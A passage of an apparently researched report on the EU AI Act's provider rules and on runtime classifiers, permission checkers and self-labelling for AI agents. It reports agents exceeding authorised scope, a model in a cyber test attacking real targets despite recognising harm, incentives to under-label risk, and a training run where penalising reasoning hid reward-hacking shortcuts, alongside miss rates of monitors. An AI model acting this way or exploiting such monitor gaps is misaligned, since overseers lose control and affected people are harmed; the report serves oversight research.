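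The document-based reading fits the Act best, but it leaves unclear what "has not been classified as high-risk" means in Article 25(1)(c). Suppose a vendor advertises its agent for every department and wrongly treats it as outside the high-risk category. If "classified" refers to the vendor's own decision, the customer meets that condition, and the vendor could try to use its mistake to pass the duties on. The better answer is that Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the customer also modifies the agent's intended purpose, and using the agent for something the vendor advertised does not modify it.

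On this reading, the vendor's duty to help a new provider matters mainly for products with a naturally narrow purpose, such as an invoice checker, whose vendors never thought to rule out using them for recruitment.

If the vendor did rule out high-risk use, the company may have another way to get its help. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Schnurr points out that this paragraph has no opt-out for a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use. The company that built a recruiting tool on a general system might therefore still have a claim on the vendor. This is much less certain for a company whose staff only used the assistant, because it has not integrated the assistant into another system.

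None of these readings deals properly with an agent that drifts into a high-risk task. DLA Piper's approach requires a user to choose that use, and in the mailbox case nobody did. The document-based reading gives a clear result if the vendor advertised the agent for everything, because the vendor was then the provider from the start. If the vendor excluded recruitment, the ranking falls outside the intended purpose, but no person has clearly changed that purpose.

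The Commission must develop guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* page. The page gives no deadline for these, though it gives one for guidance on overlaps with product law. In December 2025 the Commission said that its AI Office would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). They do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Schnurr wants them to cover both agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour and assistants that staff gradually come to use for high-risk work.

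### How deployer declarations work

Until then, vendors and customers have to settle much of this between themselves. They usually do so through a deployer declaration, in which the customer states what it will use the system for. The Act gives these declarations no formal role, and Savova notes that it contains very little on contracts between providers and deployers.

Most customers make their declaration by ticking a box to accept the provider's usage policy, which lists uses they promise to avoid. This costs the provider almost nothing, however many customers it has. But the provider learns nothing about any particular customer, because a recruitment agency and a bakery accept the same text.

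A larger customer may negotiate its own clauses. The 400-person company could agree to use the agent for contracts, invoices, scheduling and IT support, to ask the vendor before adding any Annex III use, and to compensate the vendor if it breaks the agreement. The requirement to ask first is useful because, as Schnurr notes, the Act does not appear to require a company that changes a system's purpose to tell the original provider.

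However, a contract cannot transfer the legal status of provider. Article 25(1)(a), which covers companies that put their own name on a high-risk system, allows contracts to allocate the duties differently, but point (c) has no such wording. The vendor could agree to do the paperwork or pay the costs, but an authority could still treat the deploying company as the provider.

Separate contracts also create a problem for the vendor. CEE Legal Matters asks what would happen if OpenAI banned CV screening in ChatGPT for everyone except a few high-value clients. One answer is that these are two systems with different purposes, and only the one those clients use is high-risk. That seems right if the vendor sells them a separate edition with its own documentation, but it is harder to defend if the only difference is a clause in a confidential contract.

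Administrator settings are a more useful form of declaration because they can change what the agent is able to do. The company's administrator might disconnect the recruitment mailbox, restrict the HR system to payroll staff, or require approval before the agent emails an outside address. A setting applies even if the employee has never read the policy. But settings are crude, since payroll staff who need the HR system for holiday requests can usually reach personnel files through it as well.

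Finally, a company can keep an internal register of approved tasks, listing an owner, a risk category and any conditions for each. An employee who wants to use the agent for something new asks for an entry, which prompts someone at the company to consider Article 25 before the task starts. This depends on employees recognising that a task is new, and the manager clearing a mailbox probably would not.

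### What OpenAI and Anthropic permit

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic banned high-stakes uses outright in the general policies they published in 2025. OpenAI's October 2025 *Usage Policies* prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas included employment, education, credit, essential government services, migration and law enforcement, a list that resembles Annex III.

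The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect in September 2025 treated employment as a high-risk area, along with law, healthcare, insurance, finance and others, and named CV screening as an example. It required a qualified professional to review the output and the customer to disclose its use of AI. These requirements applied only to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses.

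OpenAI's rule was broader because it covered a company's internal decisions, while Anthropic asked for more where its rule applied. It is unclear whether an employer that sorted applications internally was using Claude in a consumer-facing way, since the applicants never see the output but are the people it affects most.

The main condition in both policies was human review, but a customer could follow either policy and still be using a high-risk system under the AI Act. Neither policy would count as a consistent exclusion under the Commission's draft, because a provider that allows CV screening on conditions has not excluded it. CEE Legal Matters also raises the possibility that regulators would treat a high-risk use permitted by an acceptable-use policy as intended by the provider. Some providers have responded by prohibiting high-risk uses in their licence terms. Savova says the most advanced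 adopters of AI already examine these policies when they negotiate a licence.

Providers also revise their policies, sometimes more than once a year. A customer that accepted the terms in January may have agreed to different ones by December without anyone at the company having read them.

### What a declaration can tell a provider

A declaration gives the vendor useful information about the customer, including its sector, the departments that will use the agent and the systems it plans to connect. The vendor can check some of this with little effort. If the customer declared only contracts and invoices but connects its applicant-tracking software on the first day, someone should ask why. The declaration also records who promised what, which matters if the vendor and the customer later blame each other before an authority.

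The vendor learns much less from the declaration about the tasks themselves. If the company has declared contracts, invoices, scheduling and IT support, the declaration covers the contract summary, one of the four tasks from its busy morning. The server check probably counts as IT support, although nobody was thinking of export controls when writing the declaration. The applications fall outside the declaration, but the agent can still sort them if it has access to the files. The question about a drug dose also falls outside, and no permission setting would have stopped it.

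The mailbox request is a harder case because the manager could honestly describe it as administration. A declaration records what people at the company expect to ask for, but the agent chooses many of the steps after they ask, so even a truthful and detailed declaration can miss the regulated task.

It is unsettled how far a vendor must monitor what customers do with its agent. Schnurr asks whether providers have to monitor downstream use, and thinks it may be impossible for a provider that serves many customers through an API. He also considers it an open question whether a vendor must back a ban on high-risk use with technical safeguards. A vendor that hosts the agent can monitor use more easily because requests pass through its own servers, but its customers may have good reasons for not wanting it to read them.

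Schnurr proposes periodically checking whether many small updates to a high-risk system together amount to a substantial modification. A company could check its declarations in a similar way, by comparing its register of permitted uses with a sample of the agent's logs every six months and correcting the register or the agent's use, whichever is wrong. The company would then notice that the HR department increasingly uses the agent to compare candidates, but too late to help the people in the mailbox.

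### When the customer rejects the limits

All of these arrangements depend on the customer accepting the provider's limits, which the United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon) did not do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

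On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

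The case shows how much a limit on use depends on bargaining power. Under Article 25, a customer that overrides the vendor's limits takes on the vendor's duties, but in this dispute the vendor bore the consequences when the customer rejected its limits. The case does not indicate how a court would read Article 25, because it arose under American law and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

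The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any provider that wants to enforce its terms. To hold a customer to its declaration, a provider needs some continuing control over the product, such as the ability to block a task or withdraw access. The court accepted that a government customer may see such control as a danger in itself. A European ministry or a large bank could do the same and insist on an agent that its provider can neither observe nor restrict. The provider could still write an exclusion into the contract, but it couldn't tell whether the customer complied.

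## Can software classify an agent's tasks while it is running?

Contracts and permissions can miss tasks that nobody expected. A runtime classifier, which labels tasks or actions while the agent works, could catch these. Anthropic and OpenAI already ship similar software with their coding agents to control which commands may run. It performs much better when someone has stated the limits than when it has to infer them. There seem to be no published error rates for software that sorts an agent's live work into AI Act categories, so the evidence has to come from related uses.

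### What a classifier reads and what it sets off

A classifier can read the user's request, the agent's plan, its tool calls (instructions such as "open this file" or "send this email") and the data those calls return, but giving it more to read doesn't always help. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user authorised).

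The same omission would make a classifier for legal categories less accurate. If a manager asks the agent to tidy a folder of 120 files named only by number, only the contents show that they are job applications. Yang, Zhou and colleagues report in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) that the checker in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has more information because it also receives shortened tool outputs and can run read-only queries.

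*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a checker that works from a short report of what a command changes. In one of its cases, a user told the agent to run a deployment tool, and the tool also overwrote a source file. The command matched the user's request and its text contained no sign of the overwrite, but the report showed the lost code. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the API cost was $0.019 per task. For the agent sorting applications, such a report might show a new spreadsheet with a column headed "reject", which would be good evidence of selection.

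The designer also has to choose whether the classifier judges a message, a single action, a session, or a whole workflow, which may run for days across several agents and employees. A classifier that judges single actions can stop one before it happens. A session shows more of the pattern, but the agent may have ranked everybody by the time the pattern is clear. Judging the whole workflow comes closest to the Commission's draft guidelines, which assess linked actions together. Work split into small steps is harder to classify whichever unit the designer picks.

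The labels can be as simple as "allow" and "block". For the AI Act they would need to name an Annex III entry, and a sensible design would include "unclear". The label often depends on a score, and a threshold sets how suspicious a task must look before the software acts. A stricter threshold misses fewer risky tasks but interrupts the agent more often. Anthropic handles this tradeoff with two passes. The first is a fast filter told to err towards blocking, which flags 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The second is slower and reasons about the flagged actions. It cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the share of real overeager actions that are missed from 6.6% to 17%.

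Once the classifier has flagged a task, there are four main responses.

| Response | What happens when the agent starts ranking applicants | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The agent stops, or looks for another way to finish | A wrong label stops harmless work |
| Ask a person | The agent waits for someone at the company to approve | People approve out of habit |
| Log | The agent carries on and leaves a record | The record comes too late for the applicants |
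| Pass on | The agent hands the applications to a separately assessed recruitment system | The company has to have one |

Products often combine these. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

### When does opening a CV become recruitment?

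The tool call that opens a CV looks the same whatever the purpose. If an employee has asked for a new colleague's phone number, the task matches no listed use. If the agent is turning scanned applications into searchable text, that is a narrow procedural task and could pass the Article 6(3) filter. If the agent has just read a job description and 119 other CVs, it is probably selecting candidates, which falls under point 4(a) of Annex III. If a manager is considering promoting the employee whose CV it is, point 4(b), on managing people at work, applies.

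*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a task's risk category depends on the domain in which people use the agent. A single tool call rarely reveals that domain, so the classifier needs a record of what came before the call.

Even that record can be too short to show what the task is for. After reading ten CVs, the agent might still only be counting how many applicants heard about the job from a friend. The purpose may become clear only when the agent starts sorting people, which leaves a classifier that checks actions before they run very little time to stop it.

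### The path-based model

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) formally models this dependence on history. An agent's execution path P is the sequence of steps (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) it takes on a task. Each step has a type, an input and an output. A call to a language model is a stochastic step, because the same input can produce different outputs. A call to a tool such as a database is a deterministic step. Delegating work to another agent, which has its own path, is a composite step.

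A policy is a rule that the organisation wants its agents to follow. Kaptein and colleagues represent each policy j as a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s′, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity and registered details, Pᵢ is the path up to step i, and s′ is the action that the agent proposes to take next. Σ is a shared record covering all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have opened confidential files. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. A component called the policy engine evaluates all m policies before the action runs and combines the results into a violation score:

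vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₘ)

The score represents the probability that the action violates at least one policy. Depending on how high it is, the engine allows the action, steers the agent (for instance by pausing for human approval), or blocks the action and ends the task.

One of the paper's example policies, on data leaks, returns zero unless the proposed action sends data outside the organisation. If it does, the policy returns the sensitivity of the most sensitive data touched so far, divided by the maximum sensitivity on the scale. If an agent has read a file rated 3 out of 5 and then tries to email a supplier, the email scores 0.6. The same email would have scored zero before the agent read the file. If another policy gives the later email 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68.

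Ordinary access permissions are a special case of this function that ignores the path. They can block an agent from the HR folder, but they cannot allow it to open CVs while forbidding it to rank the people in them. Instructions in the agent's prompt do not fit the function because they make a violation less likely without preventing it.

A recruitment policy in this form might return 1 if both the path already contains a job description and several CVs and the proposed action would write a score or group label next to people's names. It could stop the agent that was clearing the recruitment mailbox as it drew up its ranking. But the rule works only if something has identified the files as CVs and the output as a ranking.

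Kaptein and colleagues want every policy to be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same record gets the same result. But it usually takes a language model to recognise a ranking that the agent has phrased as friendly advice, and the model's output can vary. The framework therefore treats that output as one more step in the path. The policy itself is then deterministic, but its result may be wrong if the model's output is wrong.

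The agent's risk category is an input too. In the paper's examples, it is a field in the agent's registration record, and one policy requires human approval before a high-risk agent takes any external action. The framework therefore covers how to enforce a category that somebody has already chosen, but not how to choose it.

The framework also gives the organisation an overall goal of getting as much useful work as possible from all its agents while keeping the expected number of violations below a limit, B. If the goal were only to limit violations, an engine could achieve it perfectly by blocking everything.

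The paper reports no experiments, and its scores are not yet real probabilities. Kyvvu, a company to which at least two of the authors belong, has built a version that treats the scores as measures of seriousness. The formula for combining scores gives a probability only if the policies are independent. If ten policies each give a harmless action a score of 0.05, the combined score is 0.40, which might be enough for a cautious company to stop the action.

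### What if high-risk tasks are rare?

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if the tasks it looks for are rare. In this hypothetical example, a provider's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which 500 (0.5%) are high-risk. The classifier catches 90% of the high-risk tasks. The table compares the results if it wrongly flags 2% or 0.2% of the other tasks.

| | 2% false alarms | 0.2% false alarms |
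|---|---|---|
| High-risk tasks found | 450 | 450 |
| High-risk tasks missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 1,990 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 18% | about 69% |

If a person needs two minutes to review each flag, the classifier with more false alarms creates about 81 hours of work a day, and the other about 22.

A provider can get a similar improvement by running the classifier only where high-risk tasks are common. Suppose all 500 high-risk tasks come from 10,000 tasks in which the agent has access to an HR system. With 2% false alarms, the classifier would flag 190 harmless tasks, and about 70% of its flags would be right. This approach works for recruitment, but it would miss an employee's question about a drug dose, which needs no special access.

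A classifier's false-positive rate per action can't be compared directly with a rate per task. If a harmless task takes 20 actions and the classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of actions, it will interrupt almost 4% of harmless tasks, assuming its errors are independent. It would therefore interrupt more harmless tasks than a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of whole tasks.

False alarms also make human review less useful, because people who approve one harmless request after another tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after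 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, but Claude Code's ordinary users also approve 97% of permission prompts.

Asking a person about every flagged task is therefore a weak safeguard unless flags are rare and usually right.

### Can language models apply the Act's categories?

In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) tested automated classification on 339 short descriptions of AI systems, written by a language model. Each description included the system's intended use, type, input data and domain, and whether the organisation was a provider or a deployer. A smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, then retrieved relevant articles of the Act and assigned each system to a category.

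| Category | Descriptions | Share of the model's labels that were right | Share of the category it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 86% | 89% |
| High-risk | 86 | 82% | 88% |
| Limited risk | 84 | 51% | 88% |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 97% | 29% |

The model put about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems in a higher category. Judging from the figures, it also wrongly labeled about 17 of the 253 systems outside the high-risk category as high-risk, a false-alarm rate of nearly 7%. At that rate, only about 6% of the high-risk flags in the assumed workload of 100,000 tasks would be correct.

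This is the closest published test to legal classification, since the model applied the Act's own categories to intended uses. It was easier than runtime classification because each description stated the purpose, which a runtime classifier would have to infer. The reference labels are also not very reliable, because the generating model wrote each description to fit a category chosen in advance, and Davvetas and colleagues say that legal experts still need to validate the results. They also define limited risk partly by Article 10, even though that article sets data requirements for high-risk systems. A larger model would probably do better than the small one they used, but it is less clear what standard its answers should be judged against.

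Specialised legal products do not reliably solve the problem. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested five purpose-built assistants and three off-the-shelf set-ups on 110 expert-curated questions about the Act, and only two of the five consistently beat the off-the-shelf set-ups. One of the harder questions concerned a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a licensed AI system and puts its own brand on it. The assistants had to identify the provisions that determine whether the system is high-risk and whether the contractor has become its provider. Such questions test the legal knowledge a runtime classifier needs, but not whether it can recognise that a series of file operations has turned into recruitment.

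People also find the classification hard. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) reports that practitioners struggled with terms the Act does not define precisely, such as "safety component", and with uses that changed over time. The paper recommends an official catalogue of classified examples. Without one, part of any classifier's measured error rate will reflect disagreement between people about the right category.

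### How often do deployed checkers get it wrong?

Software that approves or stops an agent's actions has been tested much more. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its staff, and misses on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The software missed 17% of the 52, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

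*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results for Codex. The researchers used internal traffic to measure how often the automated reviewer approves actions, and artificial cases to measure how often it stops overeager actions.

Two independent studies found far higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software tasks that made the user's goal clear but deliberately left the limits unclear. Yang and colleagues later gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, then tested the checkers again with the limits spelled out.

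| Test | Unwanted actions let through | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial overeager cases and internal traffic | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks, three products | 54–93% | 10–37% |
| Yang and colleagues, the same actions with the limits stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

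The companies' figures and the independent ones are consistent, because ordinary coding contains far fewer ambiguous requests than a test designed around them. The ambiguous tasks are probably the better guide for legal classification, because the request to clear the recruitment mailbox also has a clear goal but no stated limits.

Yang and colleagues found that the checkers usually failed because the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any data the agent had retrieved. This was true of 132 of the 143 actions that went too far. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. When the request included that limit, the checker blocked the same deletion.

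Stronger models did not reliably help. With a stronger model, Codex's checker missed 82 of 84 unwanted actions, up from 77. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second pass, which the product treats as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

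These results are encouraging for a vendor that has excluded recruitment from its agent's purpose. The vendor could copy the sentence in its manual that forbids ranking job applicants into the classifier's instructions, giving the classifier the kind of explicit limit that helped in these tests. Anthropic already lets organisations add their own rules on what auto mode must never approve.

But the gain would probably be smaller than in the experiment. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete, and they concerned facts such as who owned a file. A file has no comparable property that marks it as part of "recruitment or selection". The results also suggest that a legal classifier should read file contents. Across ten model settings, stating the limits reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs reduced them to 2%.

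Some errors remained even when the checker correctly identified the limits. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but still approved 16 of them. Its explanations for nearly all of these approvals mentioned that the action was reversible or small in scale. A legal classifier that used these criteria would misclassify some tasks, because sorting applicants falls under Annex III even if the result is easy to undo.

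A bigger difference from legal classification is that these products leave many actions unchecked. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without running the classifier. Ji and colleagues found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something went unchecked for this reason, and that the overall miss rate was 81%. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer in Codex runs only when the agent requests permission to leave its sandbox, a restricted working environment. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox.

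An agent could therefore read 120 CVs from a project folder and save a ranked list there without triggering either check. That is reasonable for products meant to prevent deleted databases and leaked passwords, but their low false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how a classifier would perform if it had to examine ordinary reading and writing.

### Sorting real agent activity by risk

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. By Claude's estimate, 73% of the calls had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering. Retrieving patients' medical records was among the riskier groups of actions, with an average risk score of 4.4.

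The study shows that software can sort agent activity at very large scale, and unlike the ambiguous coding tasks, the activity came from real customers. But it resembles legal classification least, because Claude rated how much harm an action could do rather than its legal category. An action's harm rating can differ widely from its legal category. For example, an email to a customer counts as irreversible but is usually unregulated, while an agent's list of rejected applicants is easy to delete but belongs to a high-risk use.

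Anthropic also had to judge each call separately because it could not reliably link its customers' calls into sessions. It therefore could not see the sequence of steps that distinguishes a phone number lookup from recruitment. Privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They checked the ratings against internal data where possible, but the study gives no error rate to compare with those of the permission checkers.

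### Why a correct label comes too late

Under paragraph 78 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system must already meet the requirements when it goes on the market or into service. The provider would therefore have a legal problem even if a classifier correctly recognised, within two seconds, that the agent had begun to sort 120 applications.

If nobody has tested how accurately the agent ranks job applicants, labelling the task does not provide the missing test results, technical documentation, conformity assessment or EU database entry. A manager's approval to continue does not replace the testing either. The lawful responses are then to stop the task or pass it to a system that somebody has assessed for recruitment.

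A runtime classifier is more useful for enforcing an exclusion. A vendor whose documents rule out recruitment can use one to make its agent refuse recruitment tasks. In the assumed workload, if the vendor's exclusions covered all 500 daily high-risk tasks, the classifier would stop 450 that the documents alone would not. The other 50 would still go ahead without the safeguards the Act requires for such work. The draft guidelines don't require vendors to enforce exclusions this way, but doing so would make an exclusion more convincing to an authority that suspected the vendor of relying on wording alone.

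The classifier could also help a provider that has accepted the high-risk duties for its whole agent, by switching on human approval and more detailed logging for recruitment tasks but not for calendar tasks. Kaptein and colleagues plausibly connect their policy engine to the Act's rules on logging and human oversight in this way. Their argument is weaker on documentation. They rely on the engine to reject any agent whose record lacks a purpose, a risk category or an owner, but a record with all three can still contain no evidence that the agent treats applicants fairly.

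Labelling a task can change who is responsible for it. When an agent ranks applicants without anyone noticing, it is hard to say that anyone changed its purpose. But if the classifier pauses the task and a manager approves it, the manager has knowingly chosen that use, which makes it easier to treat the company using the agent as the provider under Article 25. Logging has a similar effect over time, because a company with records of 300 tasks labelled "recruitment" will struggle to argue that they were one employee's experiment.

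## Can the agent be trusted to classify its own task?

Asking an agent which risk category its task falls under might be simpler than using a runtime classifier, because the agent already has a plan, while the classifier has to infer from the outside what the agent is doing. The available evidence supports acting on an agent's warnings but gives little reason to rely on its assurances. This evidence comes from related tests, since no published experiment seems to have compared working agents' labels for their own tasks under the AI Act with lawyers' answers.

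### Before, during and after the task

An agent can label a task before starting it. When the HR manager asks it to clear the backlog in the recruitment mailbox, it might write "email administration, unregulated" and begin. A label at this stage is early enough to prevent the work, but the agent hasn't opened any messages and can judge only the wording of the request. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. A language model scores the risk of a request in advance and estimates its own uncertainty, and a security officer reviews the request if either figure exceeds a set limit. This would help with the mailbox only if the model's uncertainty estimate reflected how vague the request was.

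The agent can also relabel the task whenever the task changes. In the mailbox example, it would do so when its plan shifts from answering messages to comparing the people who sent them. This approach best suits an agent whose task drifts, but it depends on the agent noticing the shift. A vendor could reduce that dependence by requiring a new label at fixed points, such as before the agent writes anything that compares named people.

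Finally, the agent can report afterwards, when it has the most evidence, including the applications it read, the criteria it used and the rejections it drafted. That is too late to prevent the ranking, but a recruiter could still hold back the rejections. The company would also learn from the report about work that nobody asked for, which someone would otherwise have to find in the logs.

### What the agent knows and what it gets wrong

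The agent's main advantage over a separate classifier is that it has its own plan and the full context of the task. A classifier that can't read file contents may detect only that the agent has opened 120 files. The agent has read those files, and its plan shows whether it is about to rank the applicants.

The agent may not know the user's purpose. If a manager asks for a summary of one employee's CV, the agent can't tell whether the manager is considering a promotion or writing a conference biography unless something in the context reveals it. A separate classifier has the same problem.

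A misunderstanding of the task also affects the agent's label. If the agent takes "clear the backlog" to be an administrative chore, it will probably treat the ranking as part of that chore and label it administrative. A separate classifier interprets the request afresh, but it may make the same mistake if it runs on the same model.

The agent may also have an incentive to choose a lower-risk category. Developers train agents partly by rewarding finished tasks, and a high-risk label can stop the agent from finishing.

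### Do models recognise regulated work?

The small model that Davvetas and colleagues tested on the Act's categories rated most minimal-risk systems too high, perhaps partly because the researchers told it to consider privacy, potential misuse and the effect on civil liberties. A model given that list can find a concern in almost any product.

In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), some models erred in the opposite direction, giving AI systems higher scores for compliance with the Act than human experts did. This happened despite prompts designed to discourage the models from being too agreeable. Asking GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its leniency but worsened its results on the other three measures. Of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o3 mini agreed least with the experts, but it still reached 0.624 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

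These studies tested different models on different questions, so they don't show that models generally lean one way. They suggest that the labelling instructions affect the labels a good deal. A vendor that writes the instructions for its agent's self-labels therefore partly decides the labels, even if the agent follows the instructions faithfully.

Recognising a risk also doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it. *AURA-Eval* (2026) sorts an agent's reasoning into levels of risk awareness. At the lowest level, the agent mentions no risk. At the next, it mentions something relevant, such as a permission, but only describes it. Above that, it treats the same thing as a reason for concern, which can mean labelling the risk, judging it or pausing because of it. An agent sorting applications can write "this is recruitment" and still go on to rank 120 people.

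A security incident in July 2026 shows how wide the gap can be between recognising a risk and acting on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

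Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

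This question was about harm in a hacking exercise, which is very different from classifying a task under Annex III, but it is still relevant to self-classification. An agent asked directly about its task may give a better answer than the one it has been acting on, which is a reason to ask. But a correct answer may not change what the agent does next, so something outside the agent has to enforce the label.

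### Would the label survive a rewording?

If an agent can label its own task dependably, the label should stay the same whether the manager asks it to "rank the applicants" or to "see who looks promising". No study seems to have measured this for the Act's categories. The closest evidence is about whether models keep to a position when someone challenges it. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) put 90 cases, each phrased three ways, to four open models. For all four, whether the model held firm or gave in was only moderately consistent across phrasings. Holding a position under pressure is a different skill from classification, so this result is a reason to test whether labels also change with phrasing, but it doesn't show how often they would.

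A vendor could ask the agent to classify its task several times, wording the question differently each time, and compare the answers. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) uses such a method to predict which risks matter to different groups, keeping a risk for a group only if it appears in every valid paraphrase. That suits a researcher who wants a short list of well-supported risks, but the opposite rule would be safer for legal categories. If one wording out of five produces "recruitment", someone should review the task, because that answer could be the only correct one.

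### When the user sounds like a doctor

An agent usually can't verify who is using it or why. Of the 400-person company's four morning tasks, the drug-dose question is the one whose risk category depends most on this information, since a company nurse and a worried employee might ask it for different reasons.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models' mental health advice depends on who appears to be asking. It used 19 cases, each written in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a carer describing a relative, and a person describing their own symptoms. Each case came with five questions, one open and four about particular kinds of treatment. Sending every combination to 41 models three times produced 35,055 answers, and another model coded what each answer recommended.

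| What the answer did | Clinician's version | Carer's or patient's version |
|---|---|---|
| Advised seeing a professional | 66% | 95% |
| Stated that the model was not a doctor or not qualified | 6% | 14% |
| Recommended the drug lisdexamfetamine for binge eating, when asked an open question | 92% | 36% (carer), 18% (patient) |
| Recommended either of two antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder | 83–85% | 13–19% |
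| Gave a dose when mentioning those antipsychotics | 80 of 211 mentions | 4 of 82 mentions |

The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.5 advised seeing a professional in 18% of its answers to clinicians and 86% of its answers to the others, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 93% and 94%.

Some of this is sensible, because a psychiatrist doesn't need to be told to consult one. But the only evidence of the writer's profession was how the message was written. The clinician's version used the clipped style of a medical chart and named the diagnosis, while the patient's had misspellings and missing apostrophes. Flathers and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the style. This is a concern for an agent in an office, since an employee could get the responses given to clinicians by writing in abbreviations.

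The figures for advice to see a professional are also approximate. Human coders often disagreed about whether an answer contained such advice, and they found it in 74% of a validation sample, while the coding model found it in 85%. But coding errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 29 percentage points that ran in the same direction for all 41 models.

None of the models had to put the question in a legal category. But the study shows that unverified cues about the user can change how cautiously a model treats the same facts, and they could well change how it classifies its own task. A cleaner experiment would keep the request fixed and change only the claim. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) does this for false medical statements, introducing the same claim with "I read online that" or with the words of a nurse or a board-certified physician. A test of self-classification could add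 "legal has already cleared this" or "these CVs are invented" to a request to rank applicants, and count how often the model chooses a lower-risk category. No such test seems to have been published.

### What happens when a label costs reward

An agent that labels its tasks accurately today might stop after further training. In October 2026, Google reported a related effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but solves nothing else. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

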